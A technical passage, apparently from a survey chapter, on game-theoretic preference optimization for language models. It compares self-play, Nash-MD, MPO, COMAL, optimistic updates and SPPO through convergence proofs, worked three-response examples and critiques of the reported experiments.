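After choosing a preference game, the trainer has to choose whose answers the model competes against. The opponent can be the current model, a fixed reference such as the SFT model, a mixture of the two, or an average of the model's past versions. This choice affects whether training settles near the equilibrium or circles around it.

### Self-play and the average of all past policies

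Because the game looks the same from both sides, one model can play both roles. Swamy and colleagues also prove that this single learner finds the equilibrium, although only on average. They assume a no-regret learning algorithm. Regret is the number of extra wins that the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have collected against the same opponents. After $T$ rounds of self-play it is

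$$\text{Reg}(T)=\max_{\pi'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(\pi'\succ\pi_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(\pi_t\succ\pi_t),$$

and an algorithm has no regret if $\text{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero.

Every term in the second sum is one half. Now let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy, which picks one of the $T$ past policies at random for each response. Its results are the average of theirs, so no rival can beat it more often than

$$\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\bar\pi)=\frac12+\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

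Any rival's advantage over the average policy shrinks to zero as the regret per round does. That regret usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but Swamy and colleagues show that it shrinks like $1/T$ when one policy clearly beats all the others.

The average is hard to use with a language model. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a thousand saved versions would need 14 terabytes, and a server would have to switch between them from one response to the next. Averaging the weights into one network doesn't solve this, because the merged network isn't guaranteed to behave like the mixture. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm instead returns the single version that scores best on validation data, a choice their theorem doesn't cover.

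### How plain self-play spirals outward

The standard no-regret algorithm for this game is multiplicative weights, the update that SPPO later approximates with a regression:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

Each response gains probability according to how often it beats the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

Consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Suppose the starting policy is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. A then wins 51.7% of its comparisons with the policy, B 45% and C 53.3%, so A and C gain at B's expense. A large step size of 6 makes the movement easy to see:

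| Round | Probability of A, B, C | KL distance from equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.070 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.089 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.112 | 56.0% |
| 3 | 0.42, 0.13, 0.45 | 0.145 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.29, 0.12, 0.58 | 0.187 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.66 | 0.227 | 58.1% |

The policy shifts probability toward whichever response beats its current most likely one. It moves from A toward C, and B's probability is already starting to rise again because B beats C. The policy's distance from equilibrium has more than tripled.

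The distance can never shrink in such a game, and the proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Every response then wins exactly half the time against $\pi^*$, so $P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)=\tfrac12$ for any $\pi_t$. Write $Z_t=\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$ for the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over $\pi^*$ gives

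$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)=\log Z_t-\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log Z_t\;\ge\;\eta\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,P(y\succ\pi_t)=\eta\,P(\pi_t\succ\pi_t)=\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

The change is therefore never negative. It is zero only if every response does equally well against $\pi_t$, which means $\pi_t$ is already an equilibrium.

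In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung applies this argument to two separate players and shows that their policies drift to the edge of the policy space. For any threshold, there is a round after which at least one response always has a probability below it. If the step is small enough and the equilibrium is unique, at least two of the probabilities keep collapsing and recovering forever. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that the drift also occurs with some decreasing step sizes.

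Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) find in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the policies orbit the equilibrium at a constant distance and almost always return close to where they started. The regularization in their title is a smoothing term in the learning rule. It doesn't change the game's payoffs or stop the orbit.

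For example, Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference under which each stopping place loses to places up to 45 degrees further around a circle. During training, the robot swept out full circles. Its average behavior matched the equilibrium, but any single version would lose to a rival trained to stop just ahead of it.

Plain self-play keeps orbiting only when there is a cycle among the best responses. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' analysis implies that it settles on a single response when that response is the only equilibrium, as happens with a Condorcet winner and no ties. Since the cycles measured in AI judges' verdicts are mostly rare and look like errors, plain self-play may be safe on most prompts.

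### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that, even when preferences form a cycle, the last iterate (the final policy alone) converges to $\pi^*_\tau$, the unique equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, an economists' model of players who favor better options without always picking the best.

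One round of Nash-MD has two steps.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference by multiplying powers of their probabilities: $\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$.
2. Apply multiplicative weights to the mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta_t P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$.

This is a geometric mixture, so a response that is very unlikely under either policy is also unlikely under the mixture. The algorithm needs only the current policy and the reference policy, which a trainer using a KL penalty already has in memory.

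Theorem 1 bounds the distance to the penalized equilibrium after each round:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)+2\eta_t^2.$$

The factor $1-\eta_t\tau$ comes from mixing in the reference. The term $2\eta_t^2$ allows for the same overshoot that drives plain multiplicative weights outward. Steps of $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$ shrink fast enough for the contraction to win, which gives

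$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The proof shows why the opponent is the mixture $\tilde\pi_t$. Mixing produces a difference between two KL penalties, one for $\pi^*_\tau$ and one for $\tilde\pi_t$. Playing against $\tilde\pi_t$ adds the win rate of $\pi^*_\tau$ over $\tilde\pi_t$. These terms together give the payoff of $\pi^*_\tau$ against $\tilde\pi_t$ in the penalized game, which is at least one half because $\pi^*_\tau$ is the equilibrium. With a different opponent, the win rate and the penalties would refer to different policies and wouldn't combine into this payoff.

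#### The same cycle with a penalty

Online mirror descent, a standard method for such games, makes the same update as Nash-MD except that it uses the current policy $\pi_t$ as the opponent. It still starts from the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta_t P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

Take the cycle from before with $\tau=0.1$ and the starting policy as the reference. The penalized equilibrium is about $(0.463, 0.236, 0.301)$. With the step sizes from Theorem 1, the two methods give:

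| Round | Step size used | Nash-MD policy | Nash-MD distance | Mirror descent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.56, 0.17, 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 0.53, 0.18, 0.29 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.51, 0.18, 0.31 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.32 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.49, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In this example, the penalty stops the spiral even though the steps are about as large as before. Online mirror descent gets closer than Nash-MD, so the special opponent isn't needed here.

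Nash-MD's advantage is its stronger convergence guarantee. According to Munos and colleagues, Shani and others proved that MTPO, an algorithm that uses the mirror-descent update, also converges in the last iterate. But the bound on its convergence speed, unlike Nash-MD's, depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy. A 200-token response in which every token had probability 0.3 would have a probability of about $10^{-105}$, so MTPO's guarantee is useless for a language model.

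Munos and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they don't expect self-play to converge in the last iterate, and refer to their discussion of mirror descent. That expectation fits the game without a penalty, but it is hard to reconcile with the result they cite for the penalized game.

The bound for Nash-MD is very loose. After five rounds in the example, it guarantees only that the distance is below 133, while the true distance is 0.005. With $\tau=0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiment, it guarantees a distance of at most 12.5 after 10,000 exact rounds. At that distance, the two policies' probabilities for a typical response could differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

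### From exact updates to a language model

A language model can't update the probability of every response separately, so Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient and call the result Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the current model writes $y$ and the opponent writes $y'$. The trainer then moves the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\frac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

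The opponent is again a geometric mixture, but the reference now has its own weight $\beta$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives self-play, and setting $\beta=1$ trains the policy to be a best response to the reference.

Exact sampling from the mixture would require a normalizing constant over every possible response, so the trainer approximates the mixture by mixing the two models' predictions for each next token. This produces a different distribution over whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the effect of the difference to future work.

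The experiments also keep $\beta$ fixed, whereas in Theorem 1 the weight on the reference is $2/(t+2)$, which starts at one and falls below 2% after about a hundred rounds. With $\beta$ fixed between zero and one, a policy that no longer changes is a best response to the mixture but generally not to itself, so it isn't the penalized equilibrium. That equilibrium is the fixed point of self-play with exact updates.

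Nash-EMA-PG uses an average of the model's past versions as the opponent. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1950s algorithm in which each player responds to the mixture of strategies its opponent has played so far. Instead of storing every version, the trainer keeps one extra set of weights, which is a moving average of the model's weights during training. As with merging saved models, this only approximates a mixture of the past policies.

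### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons and used it as the judge during training. All policies started from the same SFT model, which was also the reference, and trained for 10,000 steps. The researchers then used Google's larger PaLM 2 model to compare the policies' summaries.

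| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.125$ | 59.8% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.25$ | 51.9% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.375$ | 56.1% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.5$ | 50.1% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.625$ | 43.6% |
| Mixture, $\beta=0.75$ | 28.4% |
| SFT model (best response) | 14.8% |
| Moving average, faster | 46.8% |
| Moving average, slower | 32.0% |

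Mixing a little of the reference policy into the opponent seems to help, but mixing in a lot clearly hurts. The policy trained with $\beta=0.125$ also beat the self-play policy in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

How much the mixtures help is uncertain. Each win rate has a margin of error of at most 2.3 points, which accounts for the sampling of summaries but not for variation between training runs. The win rate falls by eight points between $\beta=0.125$ and $0.25$ and then rises by four, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of $\beta$. Comparing self-play with the best of six mixtures, chosen after seeing the results, also favors the mixtures.

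The failure of the best response is too large to be noise. The policy failed to optimize its own objective. Against the SFT model, with the training judge and the KL penalty included, it scored 0.933, the lowest of all the trained policies, while self-play scored 0.981. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the preference model by overfitting to the SFT model's answers, but then it should have excelled in this comparison, which is the game it trained on.

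A weak opponent may provide too little training signal. Once a model wins almost every comparison, its good and very good summaries receive nearly the same reward. The formula also subtracts a baseline of one half, which suits an opponent of equal strength. Against a much weaker opponent, almost every response gets a large positive reward even after the subtraction, and the gradient becomes noisy.

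None of this establishes that preference games beat RLHF. Munos and colleagues say that they didn't intend the experiments to show that any method is superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because RLHF used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model. They also used the same settings for all the game methods instead of tuning each one. The models were small even for the time, and every policy was trained to summarize text.

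When a trainer collects new comparisons during training, the choice of opponent also affects what the trainer learns about the judge's preferences, because the opponent's answers determine which parts of the game the comparisons cover. For example, a model that only plays itself may never produce the answers that would beat it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that exploration should include both informative responses and opponents that expose poorly learned parts of the game.

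### What the penalty costs

A larger $\tau$ speeds up convergence but moves the target. In the three-response cycle, with $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ as the reference, the trade-off looks like this:

| $\tau$ | Equilibrium of the penalized game | Distance from the original equilibrium | Best rival's win rate without the penalty | Rounds for Theorem 1 to guarantee a distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.343, 0.315, 0.342 | 0.001 | 50.5% | 8 million |
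| 0.05 | 0.402, 0.258, 0.340 | 0.016 | 52.4% | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.463, 0.236, 0.301 | 0.040 | 53.8% | 80,000 |

As $\tau$ grows, the equilibrium approaches the reference, which is 0.070 away from the original equilibrium. But a penalized equilibrium can be easier to beat than the reference model it started from. At $\tau=0.1$, the best rival's win rate against the equilibrium is slightly higher than the 53.3% that the best rival achieves against the reference.

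There is a general limit on this loss. No rival wins more than half in the penalized game, and rearranging that condition gives

$$P(\pi'\succ\pi^*_\tau)\le\frac12+\tau\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

A rival policy close to the reference can win only slightly more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. At $\tau=0.008$, a rival whose divergence from the reference is 10 higher than the equilibrium policy's could win at most 58%. But a rival that writes answers the reference almost never produces can have a divergence in the hundreds, which is too large for this limit to constrain its win rate.

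Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this bias unavoidable for regularized methods and analyze optimistic multiplicative weights without the penalty. Whether the bias is a defect depends on how reliable the judge is on text unlike the reference policy's. If it is unreliable there, a policy that beats the penalized equilibrium with such text may not be producing better answers.

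## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

A fixed KL penalty makes training converge, but to an equilibrium shifted toward the reference policy. A smaller penalty reduces this shift, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews how many updates training then needs. If the penalty is about as small as the duality gap $\delta$ the trainer will accept, the final policy reaches that gap in roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\delta$ updates, but the trainer has to fix the length of training in advance. Gradually lowering the penalty during training removes that requirement, but halving the gap then takes about 16 times as many updates.

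Later methods avoid this trade-off in two ways. Some keep the penalty but update the reference policy. Others train the model against a forecast of the opponent's next policy instead of its current one.

### Moving the reference

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, start from the same loop:

1. Take the current policy as the reference.
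2. Solve the preference game with a KL penalty toward that reference.
3. Make the solution the new reference and repeat.

Take the earlier three-response cycle, in which each response beats the next two thirds of the time and the equilibrium gives each a third. With $\tau=0.1$ and exact solutions, the loop produces:

| Games solved | Probability of A, B, C | KL distance from equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
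|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.07 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 0.463, 0.236, 0.301 | 0.04 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 0.375, 0.244, 0.382 | 0.02 | 52.2% |
| 3 | 0.312, 0.286, 0.402 | 0.01 | 51.5% |
| 4 | 0.291, 0.332, 0.377 | 0.006 | 51.4% |
| 5 | 0.299, 0.358, 0.343 | 0.003 | 50.7% |

The policy still circles, but inward, and the penalty never has to shrink.

Each solution satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{t+1})}{\tau}\right).$$

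This is the multiplicative-weights update with one change: the win rates are against the new policy, not the old one. That change reverses the spiral. Take logarithms, average once over an equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the original game and once over $\pi_{t+1}$, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)+\frac1\tau\Big(P(\pi^*\succ\pi_{t+1})-\tfrac12\Big).$$

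Neither term on the right can be negative, since no policy beats $\pi^*$. The distance to equilibrium therefore falls in every round by at least the KL divergence between successive policies. Because the distance can't go below zero, this divergence must shrink to zero. Now suppose a policy solves the game that penalizes distance from that same policy. A tiny move away adds almost no penalty, so if any response the policy can produce won more than half the time against it, moving toward that response would improve the result. Since a solution can't be improved, no such response exists, and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

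For step 2, Liu and colleagues use mirror descent with the current policy as the opponent. They prove that each update multiplies the distance to the penalized equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\tau/2$. At $\tau=0.1$, the largest step size $\eta$ their theorem allows is about 0.2, which guarantees that the distance at least halves roughly every 70 updates. Unlike the bound for MTPO, this rate doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy. Ordinary self-play with a penalty therefore has a usable guarantee without Nash-MD's special opponent.

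Wang and colleagues claim a "linear convergence rate", meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update, but this rate also applies only within each penalized game. For the original game, both papers prove convergence in the limit but don't give a rate.

### What MPO does in practice

The algorithm Wang and colleagues print departs from the loop in a way that matters. Between reference updates, it samples the opponent's answers from the frozen reference, not from the policy in training. The best policy against a frozen opponent, with a penalty $\alpha$ toward that same opponent, is

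$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\alpha}\right),$$

which is one step of plain multiplicative weights with step size $1/\alpha$. That is the method that spirals outward. With $\alpha=0.2$, the value in the safety experiments, solving the first stage exactly would raise the distance in the three-response cycle from 0.07 to 0.08. The convergence theorem assumes that both players move, so it doesn't cover this procedure.

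The procedure can still improve a model, especially where preferences have no cycles. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where lower scores are safer. The average score on one test set fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over the three rounds. A run with the same number of prompts but no self-play reached only −4.18. With GPT-4o as the judge, the third-round model beat the SFT model on 79.5% of questions and lost on 9.6%, while the model trained without self-play won on 30.1% and tied on more than half.

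An ablation that kept the reference fixed also did worse, and Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the penalized equilibrium. But it may have done worse because a fixed reference kept the model closer to its starting point. Moving further helps on a one-dimensional goal like safety, whether or not the model approaches an equilibrium. If a judge scored each response individually, $n$ exact rounds with a moving reference would give the same policy as one round with the penalty divided by $n$. A run with a fixed reference and a much smaller penalty would therefore distinguish the two explanations.

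Implementation details also made a large difference. MPO-RT, a variant that Wang and colleagues describe as theoretically equivalent, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. It scored −4.81 after three rounds and achieved about 63% of MPO's improvement over the SFT model, though it also used a smaller penalty weight.

The effect on general ability was small. Llama-3-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95 over four rounds. Three quarters of that gain came in the first round, before the reference policy had changed.

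### COMAL's two experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on a game with three responses, where b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. At equilibrium, a, b and c have probabilities $4/11$, $3/11$ and $4/11$. They gave every algorithm enough samples to make its updates nearly exact.

Iterative DPO jumped between policies that gave almost all their probability to one response. Each round it settled on a favorite, and the next round's comparisons favored whatever beat it. SPPO and iterative IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, circled much as plain multiplicative weights does. INPO, a method for the penalized game, converged to a point away from the original equilibrium. Only COMAL reached it, with 200 reference updates and 25 inner updates for each, 5,000 in all. (The step size of 0.3 was above the limit in their own theorem,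 so the theorem is somewhat cautious.)

The language-model experiment was much less exact. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 prompts each, or about 210 hours on eight GPUs. For each prompt, the model generated five answers, an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared every pair, and training used the best and worst. For the first 12 iterations, COMAL was the same as an INPO run with a light penalty. When that run stalled, they updated the reference policy and continued.

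| COMAL's win rate against | Best checkpoints | Final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, small penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, large penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |

The test used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points either way, and the 51.3% is indistinguishable from a tie. COMAL does seem more stable than INPO. It kept improving into the sixth pass through the prompts, after both INPO runs had begun to decline. Most of that advantage disappears if the trainer saves checkpoints and picks the best one.

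Even the stability result is confounded, because Liu and colleagues raised one of the regularization settings fivefold when they moved the reference. The paper lacks a control run that raises the setting but keeps the reference fixed. The same preference model also provided the training labels and scored the test outputs, so the results show how well each method optimized for that model but little about whether people would agree. Finally, the four methods' best checkpoints can be ranked without a cycle, so the problem COMAL was built to solve doesn't appear at the level of whole policies.

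### Looking one step ahead

In the moving-reference update, $\pi_{t+1}$ appears on both sides of the equation, which is why every round requires solving a game. Mirror prox, which the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004, replaces the unknown policy with a forecast:

1. Take a trial multiplicative-weights step from $\pi_t$ to a temporary policy.
2. Return to $\pi_t$ and take the real step, using win rates against the temporary policy.

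In the three-response cycle with a step size of 6, mirror prox lowers the distance from 0.070 to 0.058 and then 0.045, whereas two rounds of plain self-play raised it to 0.112, but each mirror prox step requires two rounds of sampling and two of training. Liu and colleagues describe how to run it with existing preference losses but didn't try it on a language model.

Optimistic multiplicative weights gets its forecast from the past, by assuming that the win rates will change next round as they did in the last one:

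$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\big[2P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

Optimistic methods need only one update per step. ONPO, a 2025 method for language models, is one example. EGPO, from the same year, uses extragradient steps, which are closely related to mirror prox. Chen and colleagues, in a December 2025 paper analyzing optimistic multiplicative weights, state that both ONPO and EGPO reach a gap of $\delta$ in about $1/\delta$ updates. This rate applies only to the average of the policies for ONPO, but to the final policy for EGPO.

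Chen and colleagues prove faster convergence for the optimistic update itself. If some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the final policy converges linearly to an equilibrium after a burn-in period. During the burn-in, the probability of a response in the equilibrium may have to grow back exponentially from near zero. Their bounds grow polynomially as the equilibrium's smallest probability shrinks, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially and required a unique equilibrium.

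The polynomial bound still allows very slow convergence, because the guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a thousand responses, that probability is at most one in a thousand, and its cube is at most one in a billion. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, and in their simulations with 10 responses the method converged linearly on every matrix tested. But Cai and colleagues cite a proof that, over zero-sum games in general, the algorithm's final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is compatible with linear convergence, because the linear rate depends on constants that can be arbitrarily bad.

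#### Turning an average into a final policy

Cai and colleagues take a different approach: instead of designing an algorithm whose final policy converges, they convert one whose average converges. Win rates make this possible because they are linear in the opponent. If both players use the running average $\bar\pi_t$ of an underlying algorithm's policies, the win rates that the algorithm needs can be recovered by subtraction:

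$$P(y\succ\pi_t)=t\,P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)-(t-1)\,P(y\succ\bar\pi_{t-1}).$$

The underlying algorithm runs unchanged, but the policy played is the average of its policies. Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights with $d$ possible responses, the conversion gives a gap proportional to $\log d/T$ after every round $T$, and $T$ need not be chosen beforehand. This rate is not unreasonable for language models, because even though there are $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000, the natural logarithm of that number is only about 2,300.

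The method requires exact win rates for every response. When the players see only the payoff of the responses they sample, the bound becomes $d^{1/5}T^{-1/5}$, and for $d = 10^{1000}$ the first factor is $10^{200}$. The subtraction may be why noise weakens the bound so much, since at round 100, independent errors of one percentage point in the two measured win rates would become an error of about 140 points in the recovered one. A more basic obstacle is that the method still requires fitting the average of many language models into one network, which a convergent final policy was meant to avoid.

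### The guarantees side by side

Here $\delta$ is the duality gap in the original game, and the rates leave out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Method | Equilibrium | Policy that converges | Updates needed | Main extra assumption | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | Original | Average | $1/\delta^2$ | None | One update |
| Nash-MD | Penalized | Final | KL distance shrinks as $1/T$ | Fixed penalty | One update against a mixture |
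| MPO | Original | Final | $1/\delta^2$, according to Chen and colleagues | Each penalized game nearly solved | Inner training loop |
| COMAL | Original | Final | No rate proved | Full-support equilibrium | Inner training loop |
| ONPO | Original | Average | $1/\delta$ | Each update nearly exact | Inner training loop |
| EGPO | Original, with a small enough penalty | Final | $1/\delta$ | Penalty suited to the target gap | Gradient steps only |
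| Mirror prox | Original | Final | No rate given by Liu and colleagues | Exact updates | Two rounds of sampling and training |
| Optimistic weights | Original | Final | $\log(1/\delta)$ after burn-in | Full-support equilibrium | Gradient steps only |
| Optimistic weights, converted | Original | Final, itself an average | $\log d/\delta$ | Exact win rates for all responses | One update, plus representing the average |

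### Where the assumptions fail

These theorems apply to a table of responses whose probabilities the trainer can set separately, but in a neural network, raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of thousands of others. Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation with a small neural policy and 100 responses. The optimistic update still did best, but they lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model.

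The full-support assumption, which Liu and colleagues call mild, is almost certainly false. A language model gives some probability to every string, including gibberish, so the assumption requires an equilibrium that also gives gibberish some probability. Such an equilibrium exists only if gibberish wins exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium. The assumption also fails whenever one response beats all the others. This matters less for COMAL than it might seem, because the inequality behind the inward spiral holds without full support. For optimistic multiplicative weights, however, the proven rate goes to zero as the smallest probability does.

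Inexact updates are the more serious problem. COMAL's convergence proof requires the error in solving each penalized game to shrink like $1/t^4$, so the error allowed in the third round is 81 times smaller than in the first. Nobody trains language models to such a schedule. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the three methods that need an inner training loop (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) all failed to converge with ten inner steps per update, even after an extensive search of settings. Those methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others.

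Sampling adds another error. If a trainer draws five answers per prompt and compares every pair once, each answer's win rate is estimated from four verdicts, with a standard error of about 25 points. In the three-response cycle, the largest advantage any response has over the policy is under four points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,500 verdicts. Preference models that return probabilities reduce this noise, and training pools information across prompts, but a cycle confined to one prompt would be nearly impossible to detect.

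Three rounds of training on a few samples per prompt make three rough updates without solving the game in any round, so any improvement after them can't be explained by convergence. The moving reference is the useful part of the theory. A trainer can reasonably try it when progress against a fixed reference stalls and the judge still seems reliable on the new outputs.

### Learning the game from comparisons

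The discussion so far assumes that the judge's win rates are known. When the payoff is meant to reflect human preferences, a trainer has to estimate it from a limited number of human comparisons. If the estimate is wrong, even an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may be easy to beat under people's actual preferences.

If a learned preference model is within $\epsilon$ of the true win rate for every pair of responses, no rival can beat its equilibrium policy more than $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ of the time in the true game, because none beats it more than half the time in the learned game. But a preference model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few responses, and training will steer the policy toward those responses. Measuring each pair separately is also impractical, because estimating a single win rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 comparisons,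 so 100 responses to one prompt would need about 1.9 million.

A fixed data set must also include comparisons with the responses that might beat the chosen policy. If labelers compared A with B a thousand times and never saw C, no algorithm can tell from that data whether C beats A. When each response has a score, data about good responses is enough to recommend one of them, but in a game the trainer also needs to know how the chosen policy does against everything that might beat it. Ye and others studied this problem in 2024 for the game with a KL penalty, both with a fixed data set and with comparisons collected in rounds.

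Collecting preference data in rounds lets the trainer search for rival policies missing from the earlier data, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* recommends. An inexpensive version is to have labelers compare the current policy's answers with some from older checkpoints and unrelated models, then retrain the preference model on the comparisons it predicted wrongly.

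## SPPO, which turns the game into a regression

The optimistic and moving-reference methods all modify the multiplicative weights update. Wu and colleagues kept the original update in SPPO, so it still tends to circle when preferences form a cycle. They worked on the more practical problem of applying the update to a language model, which can't set each response's probability separately. SPPO approximates the update by minimizing a squared error on a few sampled responses, like any other supervised loss.

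### From multiplicative weights to a squared loss

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update for one prompt, with step size $\eta$ and normalizing constant $Z_t$, gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)-\log Z_t.$$

The left side is the change in the response's log-probability, which a trainer can compute from the two models. The trainer can estimate the right side with the judge. The update therefore becomes a regression that fits the new model $\pi_\theta$ by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over responses from $\pi_t$. *RSPO* (2025), a later paper on regularized self-play, states the loss in this form.

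The remaining obstacle is $Z_t$, which is an average over every response the model could write. DPO gets rid of a similar constant by subtracting one response's score from another's. Wu and colleagues instead replace $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$, which gives the SPPO loss:

$$L_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

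Here $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. A response should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, become less likely if it wins fewer than half, and keep the same probability if it wins exactly half.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by imagining a judge that flips a fair coin for every pair, and so has no preferences to learn. With enough samples, every response then wins about half the time, and $\log Z_t$ approaches $\eta/2$.

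For a real judge, the accuracy depends on the step size and on how much the win rates vary. A policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half, so

$$\log Z_t=\frac{\eta}{2}+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[e^{\eta(P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2)}\Big]\approx\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)\big],$$

where the approximation holds for small $\eta$. The error is negligible when $\eta$ times the standard deviation of the win rates is well below one. It is zero only when every response does equally well, in which case there is nothing to update. Otherwise $\eta/2$ is always too low, so the targets are too high.

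*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same loss without approximating $Z_t$. It treats training as a game between a policy and a reward function. The reward function is trained to score likely winners above likely losers, with a penalty on the square of its scores. If a response wins with probability $w$, it counts as a winner with weight $w$ and as a loser with weight $1-w$. The difference is $2(w-\tfrac12)$, so the best reward is proportional to $w-\tfrac12$. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward then gives SPPO's loss.

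This explains the one half without assuming that the judge flips a coin, but it doesn't make SPPO equal to multiplicative weights. Log-ratios must come from probabilities that sum to one, a constraint that reward functions don't have, so there may be no policy that meets all the targets.

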